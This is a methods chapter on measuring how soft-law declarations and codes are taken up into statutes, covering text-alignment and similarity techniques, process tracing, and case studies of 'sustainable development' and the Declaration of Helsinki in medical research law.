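English-language documents dominate the AI lists. AlgorithmWatch says that the vast majority of the guidelines it lists come from Europe and the United States. In the Arizona State database, Kenya and Mauritius are the only countries from sub-Saharan Africa, and India is the only one from South Asia. Gornet and colleagues accept only documents in English and reject unofficial translations, because a translator can add ideas that are not in the original.

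Conclusions from an English-only sampling frame may not apply elsewhere. The frame may also make foreign codes look more persuasive than they are. An organisation in Finland or Korea has more reason to pay for an official English translation once its code has succeeded at home. If many wait until then, the frame will include foreign successes but miss failures. Researchers can reduce this bias by searching each country's documents and laws in its own language, even if that means covering fewer countries.

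Lost documents cause a similar problem. Gornet and colleagues could not access 53 of their candidate documents (7%), though some of these were behind paywalls or in formats that their software could not read. A document named in a statute is likely to survive because lawyers need it, whereas a defunct NGO's declaration can disappear with its website. In the invented example of 100 declarations, suppose that 60 of the 72 precise declarations that were not taken up survived, but only 6 of the 18 vague ones did. The uptake rate would appear to be 12% for precise documents and 25% for vague ones, although the true rates were equal.

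Old inventories preserve the titles of documents whose links no longer work. Researchers will find some of those texts in web archives or through their former authors. They should keep the rest in the sampling frame as failures with unknown wording, and recalculate the results assuming first that these documents were all precise, then that they were all vague. If the conclusion changes, the surviving documents cannot support it.

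The lists also change. An August 2021 copy of the *International Compilation of Human Research Standards* web page listed 133 countries, two more than in 2026. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of the list and, where copyright allows, of every document on it. The *Rights of Nature Database* (2024), for example, preserves an adapted version of the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's data from May 2024.

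## Detecting shared wording between documents and laws

To find laws that copy a document without naming it, researchers have to compare the wording. The methods come from plagiarism detection and genetics, and political scientists have tested them mainly on American bills.

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, traced the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, back to earlier bills in the same Congress. Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 shared wording with sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. The same method can compare a declaration with a statute, but declarations tend to be shorter than bills and less legal in style, which causes problems at almost every step.

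### Preparing the texts

Researchers begin by removing differences that don't matter. They convert both texts to lower case and delete punctuation, page headers and tables of contents. This removes, for example, the two commas that distinguish the draft Canadian code's consent sentence from the one in the current law. The Center for Public Integrity describes a 2019 investigation of copied state bills in which journalists at USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic also reduced words to their roots, so that "walks" and "walking" both became "walk".

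The lists of common words that researchers delete when cleaning texts often include "should" and "not". A coder needs these words to judge whether a law weakened a duty, so researchers should keep an untouched copy of every text.

The next step is to split the texts into units, because a copied page in a 900-page bill would hardly change the bill's overall word counts. Wilkerson and colleagues used the section as their unit, since US drafting rules limit each section, as far as possible, to a single proposition. For a declaration, the natural unit is the numbered principle, or the sentence if there are no numbered principles.

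Aligning every unit with every other takes too long. The 2009–10 Congress produced 119,704 distinct sections, which make 7.2 billion pairs. Wilkerson and colleagues kept only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences, a threshold that a single shared run of 14 words can meet. That left 1.6 million pairs, and the computation then took a couple of hours.

Linder and colleagues thought this filter too strict for bills from 50 legislatures. They used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills for each of about 500,000 state bills. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for tracing state bills to other states or to lobbyists, takes the 100 most similar texts from a collection that includes 2,400 model bills. The journalists compared nearly a million bills with more than 2,100 model bills, and required each pair to share a keyword and a run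 of six words. If a filter excludes a copied text, the later steps of the study cannot detect the copying.

### Aligning two passages

Most of these studies use the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed in 1981 to match genetic sequences. It finds the most similar pair of passages in two texts, even if they differ by small edits. In LID's version, each matching word adds 2 points, and each mismatch or gap (a word that only one text has) subtracts 1.

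The program fills in a grid with one text down the side and the other along the top. H(i, j) is the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other:

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

Here s(i, j) is 2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The last two terms account for gaps. The zero lets an alignment start anywhere, so unrelated text before a match does not lower the match's score.

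This grid compares six words from the Canadian privacy code (down the side) with six from the OECD's privacy guidelines (along the top):

| | the | knowledge | or | consent | of | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| knowledge | 1 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| and | 0 | 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| consent | 0 | 2 | 2 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| of | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **7** | 6 |
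| the | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | **9** |

The score rises to 4 over the first two words, drops to 3 at the mismatch between "and" and "or", and then rises to 9. To recover the matching passage, the program starts at the highest number in the grid and works back until it reaches a zero.

### One consent clause, two scores

The consent principle in the Canadian Standards Association's *Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information* (1996) is 21 words long and begins "The knowledge and consent of the individual are required". The Government of Canada's current text of Schedule 1 repeats all 21 words in the same order, which gives a score of 42, the highest possible for a passage of that length.

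The OECD's matching principle calls for limits on collecting personal data and says that organisations should obtain the data, where appropriate, "with the knowledge or consent of the data subject". The OECD's 1980 original has the same wording. The OECD principle scores 9 when aligned with the Canadian one, all from the six words in the grid. The longest run of consecutive words they share is "consent of the", so the journalists' six-word filter would have excluded the pair, as would the ten-word one.

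The Canadian code's introduction says that it was based on the OECD guidelines, so the low score is a false negative. It is a fairly typical one, because the committee kept the idea but rewrote the sentence. The committee also changed "or" to "and", which makes the principle stricter but lowers the score by only three points.

Alignment can also give a high score to two passages that differ in legal force. In a 25-word sentence about outside contractors, the code says that an organisation "should" use contracts or other means to protect the data it hands over, while Schedule 1 says "shall". The pair scores 47 out of 50 even though a recommendation has become a duty. Schedule 1 also replaces "should" with "shall" in at least five other clauses. No reasonable cutoff would catch this change, so a coder has to read the verbs.

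Scores from different studies are not comparable, because each study chose its own points:

| Study | Unit | Match | Mismatch | Gap | Cutoff | Score of a verbatim consent principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkerson and colleagues | Character | 2 | −1 | −5 to open, −0.5 to continue | 1,046 | About 290 |
| Linder and colleagues | Word | 3 | −2 | −3, less for later words | About 50 | 63 |
| Data Science for Social Good | Word | 2 | −1 | −1 | 100 | 42 |

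Linder and colleagues took their point values from an earlier test in which researchers tried different settings on 165 bills that experts had already checked for copying. Wilkerson and colleagues used values that are fairly standard in genetics and left the search for better ones to later work.

Two of the three cutoffs would reject a perfect copy of the consent principle because it is too short. LID's cutoff requires at least 50 matching words, and many principles in declarations are shorter than that. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the score by the maximum possible for the shorter passage, which gives 100% for Schedule 1 and 21% for the OECD. They still need a minimum length, because otherwise any four-word legal cliché would also score 100%. They can also count matches across the whole document. One short principle might match by chance, but all ten of the Canadian principles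 appear in Schedule 1 in their original order.

### Discounting stock phrases

Bills contain a lot of boilerplate, such as clauses that set up commissions or require reports, which is not evidence of where a bill came from. When Wilkerson and colleagues labelled 3,400 alignments by hand, boilerplate was the largest category. They trained a program to recognise it, but boilerplate still accounted for most of the remaining false matches. They then added a cruder filter, keeping only matches that contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended". This filter kept 99.7% of the genuine matches in their sample and 70% of the others. It works well for bills but would remove the Canadian consent principle, which uses none of those words.

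Linder and colleagues avoided hand-labelling by reducing the score of any match that resembles many other matches:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 random matches)

Similarity here runs from 0 to 1. A match with a raw score of 100 drops to 80 if its average similarity is 0.2, and to 30 if it is 0.7. This discount treats boilerplate as a matter of degree, which seems right because a definition can be both routine and informative. But a discount of just over a fifth would put even a consent principle copied verbatim below the cutoff of 50.

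Soft law has its own stock phrases. The Canadian code requires organisations to collect information "by fair and lawful means", and the OECD guidelines use "by lawful and fair means". If either phrase appears in a statute, it could have come from any of several privacy documents, or from an older text that they all drew on. The random sample for the discount should therefore include other declarations and laws on the same subject, not just legislation in general. Otherwise the phrase will look rarer than it is, and the match will seem to be stronger evidence of borrowing than it is.

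### Choosing a cutoff

Two numbers describe how well a cutoff works. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really involve copying, and recall is the share of real copies that the program flags. Suppose coders have read 1,000 pairs of clauses and found 50 real copies:

| Cutoff | Pairs flagged | Real copies among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 45 | 75% | 90% |
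| High | 32 | 30 | 94% | 60% |

Raising the cutoff removes 13 false alarms at the cost of 15 real copies.

Precision also depends on how rare copying is. If the low cutoff were applied to 10,000 pairs that also contained only 50 real copies, the program would still flag 45 of the copies, but at the same error rate it would raise about 157 false alarms instead of 15. Precision would fall from 75% to 22%. Most declarations never reach a statute, so a precision figure taken from a study of bills will probably be too high for them.

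Wilkerson and colleagues measured precision of 65% and recall of 97.3% at their cutoff of 1,046. The recall figure is less impressive than it looks because the test sample came only from the stronger half of the alignments. It also included only pairs that had passed the ten-word filter, so it leaves out any copying the filter missed. Three people labelled the pairs and agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a pair shared a policy idea.

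The journalists preferred precision, so they reported only bills that scored 80 or more out of 100. The score was based on the longest run of words a bill shared with a model and on how many shorter runs the two shared. The journalists estimated that another 10,000 bills that scored below 80 were probably copies. Caution makes sense for a newspaper accusing legislators of copying. A study of uptake can use a lower cutoff because a coder will read every match before grading it, and because a missed copy would be wrongly counted as a failure of uptake.

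Manual checks should include a random sample of pairs below the cutoff, because the flagged pairs alone aren't enough to estimate recall. They should also look for outside confirmation. For example, Wilkerson and colleagues matched a rule in the health reform, that employers must give nursing mothers break time, with one in a Senate bill that had died in committee. The aligned text covered only 59% of one section and 55% of the other, but Carolyn Maloney, who had sponsored an identical bill in the House, said on her website that the provision came from her bill.

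### Word counts and embeddings

Cosine similarity is a simpler method. It counts how often each word occurs in two texts, treats each set of counts as a vector, and divides the product of the vectors by their lengths:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Cosine similarity based on word counts ranges from 0, when two texts share no words, to 1, when they use every word in the same proportions. The Canadian consent principle and its OECD counterpart have a moderate score of 22 / √(29 × 58) = 0.54, but "the", "of" and "and" contribute 16 of the 22 points in the numerator. Without those three words, the score is 0.26.

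Cosine similarity ignores word order. It gives "by fair and lawful means" and "by lawful and fair means" a perfect score of 1, while alignment gives them 4 points out of 10. The cosine score is more accurate here because the phrases mean the same thing, but cosine would also give a 1 to a clause and a nonsensical reshuffling of its words.

Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied which legislatures copy by measuring the cosine similarity of nearly 400 state bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. Indiana's law on leaving unwanted infants in safe places scored 71.2 out of 100 against an earlier Texas law, although Indiana set a lower age limit and protected the identity of the person leaving the child. Because any two bills on one subject share some vocabulary, Jansa and colleagues kept only each law's highest score against earlier adopters. This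 approach works when every text is known to concern the same policy, but in a search across all legislation it would mostly find laws on the same topic.

Linder and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 bills from lists that the National Conference of State Legislatures had compiled by subject. Each method had to predict which bills were on the same list. On a measure that combines precision and recall across all cutoffs, alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. Two bills can be on the same list without sharing a sentence, so the small gap between the methods doesn't show that word order is unimportant for detecting copying.

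Neither method detects synonyms, a problem sentence embeddings are meant to fix. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity of two sentences' lists.

A high embedding score alone is weak evidence. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, collected pairs of subsections from congressional bills whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Human coders sorted 4,721 of these pairs into five classes, from unrelated to identical, and judged 51% unrelated.

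Kim and colleagues got better results by training language models on the human labels. The best model scored about 77 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged here over the five classes. Smith-Waterman alignment scored 38. On a second set of bill sections, labelled by Wilkerson and colleagues, both methods' results had a correlation of about 0.58 with the human judgments. Alignment often put a pair in the wrong class but still ranked the pairs in roughly the right order, which is enough for choosing what a coder should read first.

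Even with extra training data, the best model scored an F1 of only 52 on "partially related" pairs, which share less than half their text. A declaration and a law that borrows part of it would usually fall into this class. Kim and colleagues also excluded passages of 30 words or fewer because similarity is hard to judge at that length, so their results don't cover passages as short as the consent principle.

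### What similar meaning cannot establish

*Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (Albayrakoglu and Aydin, 2026) used embeddings to compare the EU AI Act with encyclopedia entries on three ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules, consequentialism by their results, and virtue ethics by the character of the person acting. Deontology was closest to both the act's recitals and its articles under all eight embedding models.

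The raw scores mean little by themselves. One model scored deontology against the articles at 0.43, and another scored it at 0.95. Two of the eight models scored every theory between 0.92 and 0.95, so a researcher who used only one of them might have concluded that the act closely follows all three theories. Albayrakoglu and Aydin instead compared rankings within each model. Even then, the order of the other two theories sometimes changed with the method of averaging over sentences.

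The ranking does not show where the act came from. Albayrakoglu and Aydin acknowledge that similarity cannot distinguish borrowing from a shared tradition or from independent work on the same problem. They also note that the act may seem deontological only because deontology is about rules and statutes consist of rules. A regulation on fishing quotas might score just as high. They recommend testing this by comparing the act with a large set of other laws.

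A study of uptake needs the same kind of baseline. If an AI law has a similarity of 0.8 to one declaration, the researcher should also measure its similarity to rival declarations on the same subject and to laws passed before the declaration existed. If those similarities are 0.79, the 0.8 is not evidence of uptake.

### Language models as coders

A language model can also read two clauses and apply the coding rules directly, as a human coder would. The models that Kim and colleagues tested are tiny by 2026 standards, so current ones can probably recognise restated ideas much better. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, built an assistant that looks up data on the US Congress and used it to reconstruct a published index of legislative gridlock. Their proof of concept did not test clause matching, but their advice to give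 the model one small task at a time applies here too, so each prompt should contain one pair of clauses rather than two whole documents.

Alignment fails when the document and the law are in different languages, and this is where language models should help most. Canada's privacy act is law in both English and French, and the French version would score close to zero against the English code. If an official translation of the document exists, researchers can align the law with that. If not, they can use a model to compare the meanings directly, or translate one text first. But translation software tends to produce the most common phrasing, so it can make two independent texts look alike.

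A model may also report a match based on its training data, without comparing the clauses. This is more likely with the Canadian code, whose history is widely documented, than with an obscure declaration. Such errors would make famous documents look more successful, which is the bias that a sampling frame is meant to prevent. Removing names, dates and clause numbers from the prompt reduces the risk, although a model may still identify a document from a well-known sentence.

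Researchers can require the model to quote the words it matched, then use an ordinary text search to check that both passages contain them. They should also test the model on pairs that people have already coded. The coders in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.81. A model that agrees with human coders about that well could do most of the reading, leaving people to check the matches that would change a grade.

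## Testing whether the document caused the legal text

A declaration and a statute can come to share a clause in at least four ways without the declaration having had any effect.

The soft law document and the legal text may both have taken their wording from an older text. The Canadian privacy code drew on the OECD's guidelines, for example, so a foreign statute that resembles the code might have taken its wording from the guidelines instead. If the code's committee altered a phrase from the guidelines and the foreign statute has the altered version, the code is the more likely source.

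A document may also restate existing law. Professional societies often do this on purpose, because their members want to know what the law requires. For example, a surgeons' code and a later statute may both require the patient's consent decades after courts began to require it. The researcher therefore has to look for statutes and judgments older than the document, including foreign ones.

Sometimes the same people draft both texts. A professor who writes a society's code and then advises the ministry may simply reuse a sentence from the code. The test is whether the professor would have got the clause into the bill if the society had never published the code. If the ministry accepted the clause because a respected society had endorsed it, the code did influence the bill.

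A legal text may match a soft law document because the rule they share is obvious. Two committees writing rules on medical records will probably both require confidentiality, even if neither has heard of the other. Shared arbitrary details are the best evidence that the texts were not written independently. Many drafters would choose a 30-day deadline, but few would choose 17 days, and hardly any would make the same numbering mistake by chance.

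### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case. The researcher works out what evidence the cause should have left at each step, then looks for it.

A claim must pass a hoop test to survive. For uptake, the drafters must have been able to see the document before they settled the wording, which may be years before the law passed. Passing this test proves little, since hundreds of other documents were available too. Passing a smoking gun test strongly supports a causal explanation, while failing one weakens the explanation without eliminating it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. An example of a smoking gun would be a memo in which a drafter wrote "use clause 4 of the society's code". Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, writes that passing a hoop test is necessary for sustaining a hypothesis and passing a smoking gun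 test is sufficient.

Real evidence is rarely so clear-cut, because a society may have circulated a draft long before the official publication date, and a memo may name a document only to impress a minister. To deal with this, Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites. They replaced the named tests with explicit probabilities, which they consider a better foundation for this kind of research.

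### Records to look for

Drafting instructions, in which a ministry tells its lawyers what a bill should do, are probably the most valuable record. Officials write them before the text exists and don't expect the public to read them, so they have little reason to name a document for show. But governments can keep these instructions closed for decades. Successive drafts of the bill are a partial substitute, because they show when a clause first appeared.

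Committee testimony is easier to get. Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, matched testimony to the US Congress against the text of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and later extended the comparison to four major financial bills. This shows whose language ended up in the law, but witnesses often comment on a bill that already exists, so they may be repeating its words. The researcher should check that the clause was missing from versions of the bill from before the hearing. Lerner also counted how often members of Congress cited think tanks, and describes them as citing organisations to justify bills they were already writing or trying to pass. Such a citation shows that a politician found the document useful, but not that it shaped the text.

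The same caution applies to explanatory notes, which governments publish with a bill to explain and defend it. Their writers have a motive to name a respected medical society and to leave out a church, so a church's absence from the notes is weak evidence that it had no influence.

Consultation responses show whether an organisation asked for a clause. They are most useful when the ministry published a draft before the consultation and a revised one afterwards. Even then, many other respondents may have asked for the same change.

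Interviews can fill gaps in the files, but memories fade and people like taking credit. The claim on Carolyn Maloney's website that a provision of the US health reform came from her bill would be much weaker evidence without the matching text. It helps to ask drafters which documents they used before mentioning the one under study.

### A worked example from even odds

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate:

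odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the document mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose the researcher starts at even odds, or 50%. Each row below is a separate calculation from that starting point, with invented figures.

| Evidence | Chance if the document mattered | Chance if not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
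| A drafting memo that names the document | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% |
| A full search of the files finds no such memo | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 38% |
| Drafters could see the document in time | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 66% |
| Drafters could not see it in time | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 2% |

Similar wording is very likely if the document influenced the legal text, but it barely changes the estimate because it is also fairly likely if the document had no influence. The memo is much stronger evidence. It is less likely than not even if the document had influence, but it would be very unlikely otherwise.

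The ratios for separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied if the pieces are independent both when the document mattered and when it did not. Together, the wording and the memo give odds of 30 to 1 that the document mattered, or 97%, so the wording adds almost nothing once the memo is found. Similar wording followed by a fruitless search of the files gives 48%, slightly below the researcher's starting estimate. But an alignment score and an embedding score for the same two clauses are nearly the same evidence, and multiplying their ratios would count it twice.

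The 60% in the top row also averages over very different rival explanations, so it is better to run the calculation against each one separately. If both texts copied the same earlier text, similar wording might be 90% likely, just as it would be if the document mattered, and the match would not help distinguish the two explanations. If the drafters worked independently, similar wording might be only 10% likely, and the match would raise a 50% probability that the document mattered to 90%.

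A starting probability of 50% is often too high. In the invented sampling frame used earlier, laws took up only 2% of documents. If the starting probability is 2%, the memo raises it to just 29%, and the memo and the wording together raise it to 38%. A researcher might reasonably start higher for a document that already looks like the statute, but must not then count the resemblance again as new evidence.

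All these inputs are guesses, so the researcher should write them down before opening the files, then test how much the answer changes when they change. If the ministry routinely listed every submission it received, a memo naming the document might be 10% likely even if nobody had used it, and the 95% would fall to 80%.

### Placebo comparisons

Placebo documents, which could not have influenced the law, provide a baseline for similarity scores.

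The most useful placebos are similar documents that appeared too late to influence the statute. Suppose a 2010 statute gets 40% of the maximum alignment score against a 2006 declaration. The researcher collects 20 declarations on the same subject from 2011 to 2015 and scores them too. If six of them reach 40%, the 2006 declaration's score is not unusual. If none does, it ranks first of 21, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Some late documents may have copied the statute, which would make the test too harsh, so it is best to exclude any that cite it.

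Comparing the law with a document from the same organization on another subject helps show how much of the textual match comes from drafting style. For example, a medical society's code on organ donation and its code on advertising might both match a transplant law at 15%, only because the society and the legislature both write in numbered duties. Only the part of a score above 15% would then need another explanation.

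Placebos are good at detecting similarities that come from shared vocabulary or obvious rules. They can miss an earlier source that only the declaration and the statute used, and they cannot show that the same professor wrote both. Checking those explanations still requires the drafting records.

### From "sustainable society" to "sustainable development"

In 1974 the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and other churches, held a conference on science and technology in Bucharest that closed with a call for a "sustainable and just society". In a news release, the World Council of Churches (2024) repeats the claim that nobody had previously applied sustainability to society in relation to the environment. "Sustainable development" is now common in environmental statutes, so this call could be one of the most successful church documents in modern law.

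The timing is consistent with influence. The Council published extracts from the conference in 1974 as *Search for a just and sustainable society*. In *Impact of Science and Technology on Society*, Abrecht (1977), the Council's director for church and society, quotes the report's four conditions for a sustainable society. Such a society would share scarce goods fairly, keep food needs and pollution well within the planet's capacity, and use non-renewable resources no faster than technology added to them. Natural climate swings would not harm its activities.

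The origin of the phrase is less clear. Anker (2020), in *The Sustainable Society*, credits Jørgen Randers, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that predicted an end to growth in population and production. Delegates from poorer countries in Randers's working group did not want to hear about limits. The group's chairman, Charles Birch, wrote in a memoir published 19 years later that Randers had suggested "the ecologically sustainable society" over coffee as a more positive phrase.

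Anker says Randers coined "sustainable society" in 1974, but also quotes "a sustainable global society" from Randers's 1973 thesis. *A Blueprint for Survival*, a special issue of the British magazine *The Ecologist*, had used "sustainable society" in January 1972, and The Ecologist says the issue reportedly sold about 500,000 copies. *The Limits to Growth* asked for a world system that was "sustainable without sudden and uncontrolled collapse". The churches therefore seem to have adopted a secular phrase. But the US National Council of Churches helped pay for Randers's thesis, and Anker finds that in 1975 people discussed the sustainable society almost exclusively in circles connected to the World Council.

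The idea of sustainability could have reached governments early. The churches had met in Bucharest partly to prepare for the UN's World Population Conference, which opened in the same city the following month, but Anker found no references to sustainability in the conference's reports.

The phrase then spread through secular texts. Anker's chapter *Our Common Future* lists a 1977 anthology, *The Sustainable Society*, that does not discuss religion, and a 1979 Worldwatch Institute report with "Sustainable Development" in its subtitle. The same words are in the subtitle of the *World Conservation Strategy* (1980), which IUCN, an international conservation union, produced with input from governments and NGOs. In December 1983 the UN General Assembly set up a commission, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, to propose strategies "for achieving sustainable development". The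 phrase was thus in the commission's mandate before Brundtland used it in her 1984 opening speech, which Anker credits with reviving it.

Some church papers did reach officials. A 1977 issue of the bulletin of the IAEA, the intergovernmental nuclear agency, cites the Bucharest report, but in a discussion of nuclear power. The phrase could also have spread without the churches. UK Green History lists a Robert Allen as deputy editor of *The Ecologist* in 1972 and a credited co-author of its *Blueprint*. *How to save the world* (Prescott-Allen and Scott, 1980) presented the conservation strategy to general readers. Robert Allen and Robert Prescott-Allen may be the same man, though the similar names are not proof. If they are, he could have brought the phrase with him from *The Ecologist*.

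Randers offers a more direct link to Brundtland. He joined Norway's Labour Party, and the former industry minister Finn Lied, who wrote a report for Randers's research group, later advised Brundtland on chairing the commission. But because Randers had ties to both the Bucharest conference and the party, he could have carried the idea to Labour politicians even if the conference had never happened. Brundtland's foreword to the commission's report, *Our Common Future* (1987), presents it instead as the successor to reports by Willy Brandt's and Olof Palme's commissions.

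The commission's report defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1999 repeats the definition, with 18 consecutive words in common. This is strong evidence that the Act took the definition from the report, directly or through another text, but governments created the commission.

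Little of the churches' text appears in the Canadian definition. The Bucharest report called for a stable population and "a fixed material wealth per person", and the definition requires neither. The closest church-related wording is in a lecture that Randers gave to a World Council committee in 1971, on the needs of people "who will live on the planet 100 years from now". Yet the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 had already made it federal policy to meet the requirements of "present and future generations of Americans". That law predates the Bucharest report and is closer to the Canadian definition than the report is, so the definition's resemblance to the churches' text is weak evidence of their influence.

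On the uptake scale, the Bucharest report scores 0 for the Canadian act, which does not name it and contains no idea distinctive to it. The churches may still have helped keep the phrase in use. Suppose, generously, that there is a 70% chance that secular writers got the phrase from church circles, a 40% chance that the conservation union or the UN then got it from those writers, and a 95% chance that statutes got it from the UN. The chance of the whole chain is then about 27%. The middle step is the least likely, and it could be tested by checking the drafts and letters behind the 1980 strategy and the 1983 resolution. A note there citing the Bucharest report would change the estimate far more than finding another similar sentence would.

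## The Declaration of Helsinki in medical research law

In June 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of recommendations for doctors who carry out research on people. Governments had no vote on the text, but many later named it in their laws, so its uptake is far easier to trace than that of the churches' phrase "sustainable society".

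The association has revised the Declaration eight times, in 1975, 1983, 1989, 1996, 2000, 2008, 2013 and 2024, and added notes of clarification in 2002 and 2004. Under the 1975 revision, researchers were to submit their plans to an independent committee. The 2013 version was still "addressed primarily to physicians". In the 2024 version, the association calls on everyone involved in medical research to uphold the Declaration's principles, and refers to "participants" instead of "subjects". Legislators who cite the Declaration therefore have to specify one of nine versions or leave the version open.

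### Grading the laws that name it

A US regulation that no longer exists gets the highest grade. Drug companies usually test a drug under an investigational new drug application (IND), which they file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they can also rely on foreign trials run without one. As FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies* (2008) explains, such a trial used to count only if it had followed the principles of the 1989 Declaration or the local law, whichever protected the individual more. The regulation also printed the 1989 text, so it earns a 5. The grade is marked "conditional" because a company could avoid the requirement by running the trial under an IND. Trials inside the United States under an IND never had to follow the Declaration.

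In the EU, Directive 2001/20/EC on clinical trials cites the 1996 version of the Declaration in a recital, as an example of the human rights protection on which trials should be based. This citation scores a 1. A coder might argue for a 2 because the directive's articles require approval by an ethics committee, an idea found in the Declaration since 1975. But by 2001 that idea was no longer distinctive of the Declaration, since American regulations had required similar committees for decades.

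Directive 2005/28/EC went further. Its Article 3 requires trials to follow the 1996 version of the Declaration, so it receives a grade of 4, with a static reference. Regulation 536/2014, which replaced the directives' system, moved the Declaration back to a recital, citing the 2008 version, and this returned the grade in EU law to its original 1.

The UK's 2004 clinical trials regulations took up the Declaration less directly. They required trials to follow ethical principles that "have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki". The phrase comes from E6, a 1996 guideline on good clinical practice by the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and manufacturers from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote common technical rules. The provision gets a 4 because a reader has to open the Declaration to find the principles, but it is a weak 4 because the phrase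 doesn't specify which principles count.

| Provision | What it did with the Declaration | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| US drug regulation, until October 2008 | Printed the 1989 text and required certain foreign trials to follow it | 5, conditional |
| Directive 2001/20/EC | Cited the 1996 version in a recital | 1 |
| UK regulations of 2004 | Required trials to follow principles originating in it | 4 |
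| Directive 2005/28/EC | Required trials to follow the 1996 version | 4 |
| Regulation 536/2014 | Cited the 2008 version in a recital | 1 |

The American regulation has the highest grade but covered only some foreign trials, whereas the 2005 directive applied to clinical trials of medicines across the EU.

### The placebo dispute

The Declaration's most disputed passage concerns whether researchers may give patients a placebo when an effective treatment already exists. New treatments are compared with an inert substance in placebo-controlled trials and with an existing treatment in active-controlled trials.

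*Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* (Skierka and Michels, 2018) sets out the arguments for and against placebo controls. Supporters say that a comparison with an existing drug can't always show whether a new one works, since two drugs that perform alike might both have failed in that trial. Placebo trials also need fewer patients and cost less. Some supporters accept temporary discomfort for patients on placebo but not a risk of death or permanent damage. Opponents reply that a doctor's duty to the patient in the trial outweighs what society might learn. They also say that doctors and future patients need to know whether a new drug is better than the current one, which a placebo trial doesn't show.

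The association has moved back and forth between these positions:

| Version | When a placebo was acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1975 | No mention of placebos, but every patient should get "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method" |
| 1996 | Where no proven method exists |
| 2000 | Where no proven method exists, with new treatments to be tested against the best current ones |
| 2002 note | Also for compelling methodological reasons, or for a minor condition with no added risk of serious harm |
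| 2008 | Also for compelling methodological reasons, if patients face no risk of serious or irreversible harm |
| 2013 | As in 2008, but only "additional" risks of such harm count |

The 2002 note gave two separate exceptions, so a good methodological reason was enough by itself. The 2008 version required both a good methodological reason and the absence of serious risk. This change is easy to miss and would barely lower a similarity score between the two texts.

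The 1989 text, which the American regulation printed, kept the 1975 sentence about the best proven method. Read literally, that sentence would have ruled out giving anyone a placebo instead of an effective treatment. Yet the American reply to Skierka and Michels' survey described the Declaration as "reasonably ok on the matter of placebos" until the 2000 version "essentially banned" them where a therapy existed. American officials had evidently read the older sentence loosely. Even when a regulation makes a document's words law by printing it in full, the regulator still decides what they mean in practice.

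### Why the FDA dropped the Declaration

In June 2004 the FDA proposed removing the Declaration from its regulations, and it issued the final rule in April 2008. The agency instead required good clinical practice, which it defined as a standard for running trials that makes the data credible and protects participants. The definition includes informed consent and review by an independent ethics committee.

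The FDA gave three main reasons. First, standards had developed since 1989, and E6 set out each party's duties in more detail. Second, the agency needed reliable data, but the Declaration condemned badly designed trials without offering guidance on how to run a good one. Third, the World Medical Association could change the Declaration without the FDA's agreement, which might confuse companies about which rules applied.

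Four of the 32 public comments disputed the last reason. They correctly argued that no later revision could enter US law without the FDA's consent, because the agency had confirmed in 2001 that its regulation referred to the 1989 version. The FDA answered that the potential for confusion might grow with each revision, and that updating the regulation every time would be a burden, and impossible if a revision conflicted with US law.

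The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to two paragraphs of the Declaration's 2000 version. In its view, paragraph 29, on placebos, conflicted with US law because it would have imposed a different standard of trial design from the "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the law required. Paragraph 30 said that every patient should be assured of access afterwards to the best methods the trial had identified. The agency considered this a matter of health policy, outside its job of checking that drugs are safe and effective. It could therefore keep the 1989 text but not update it.

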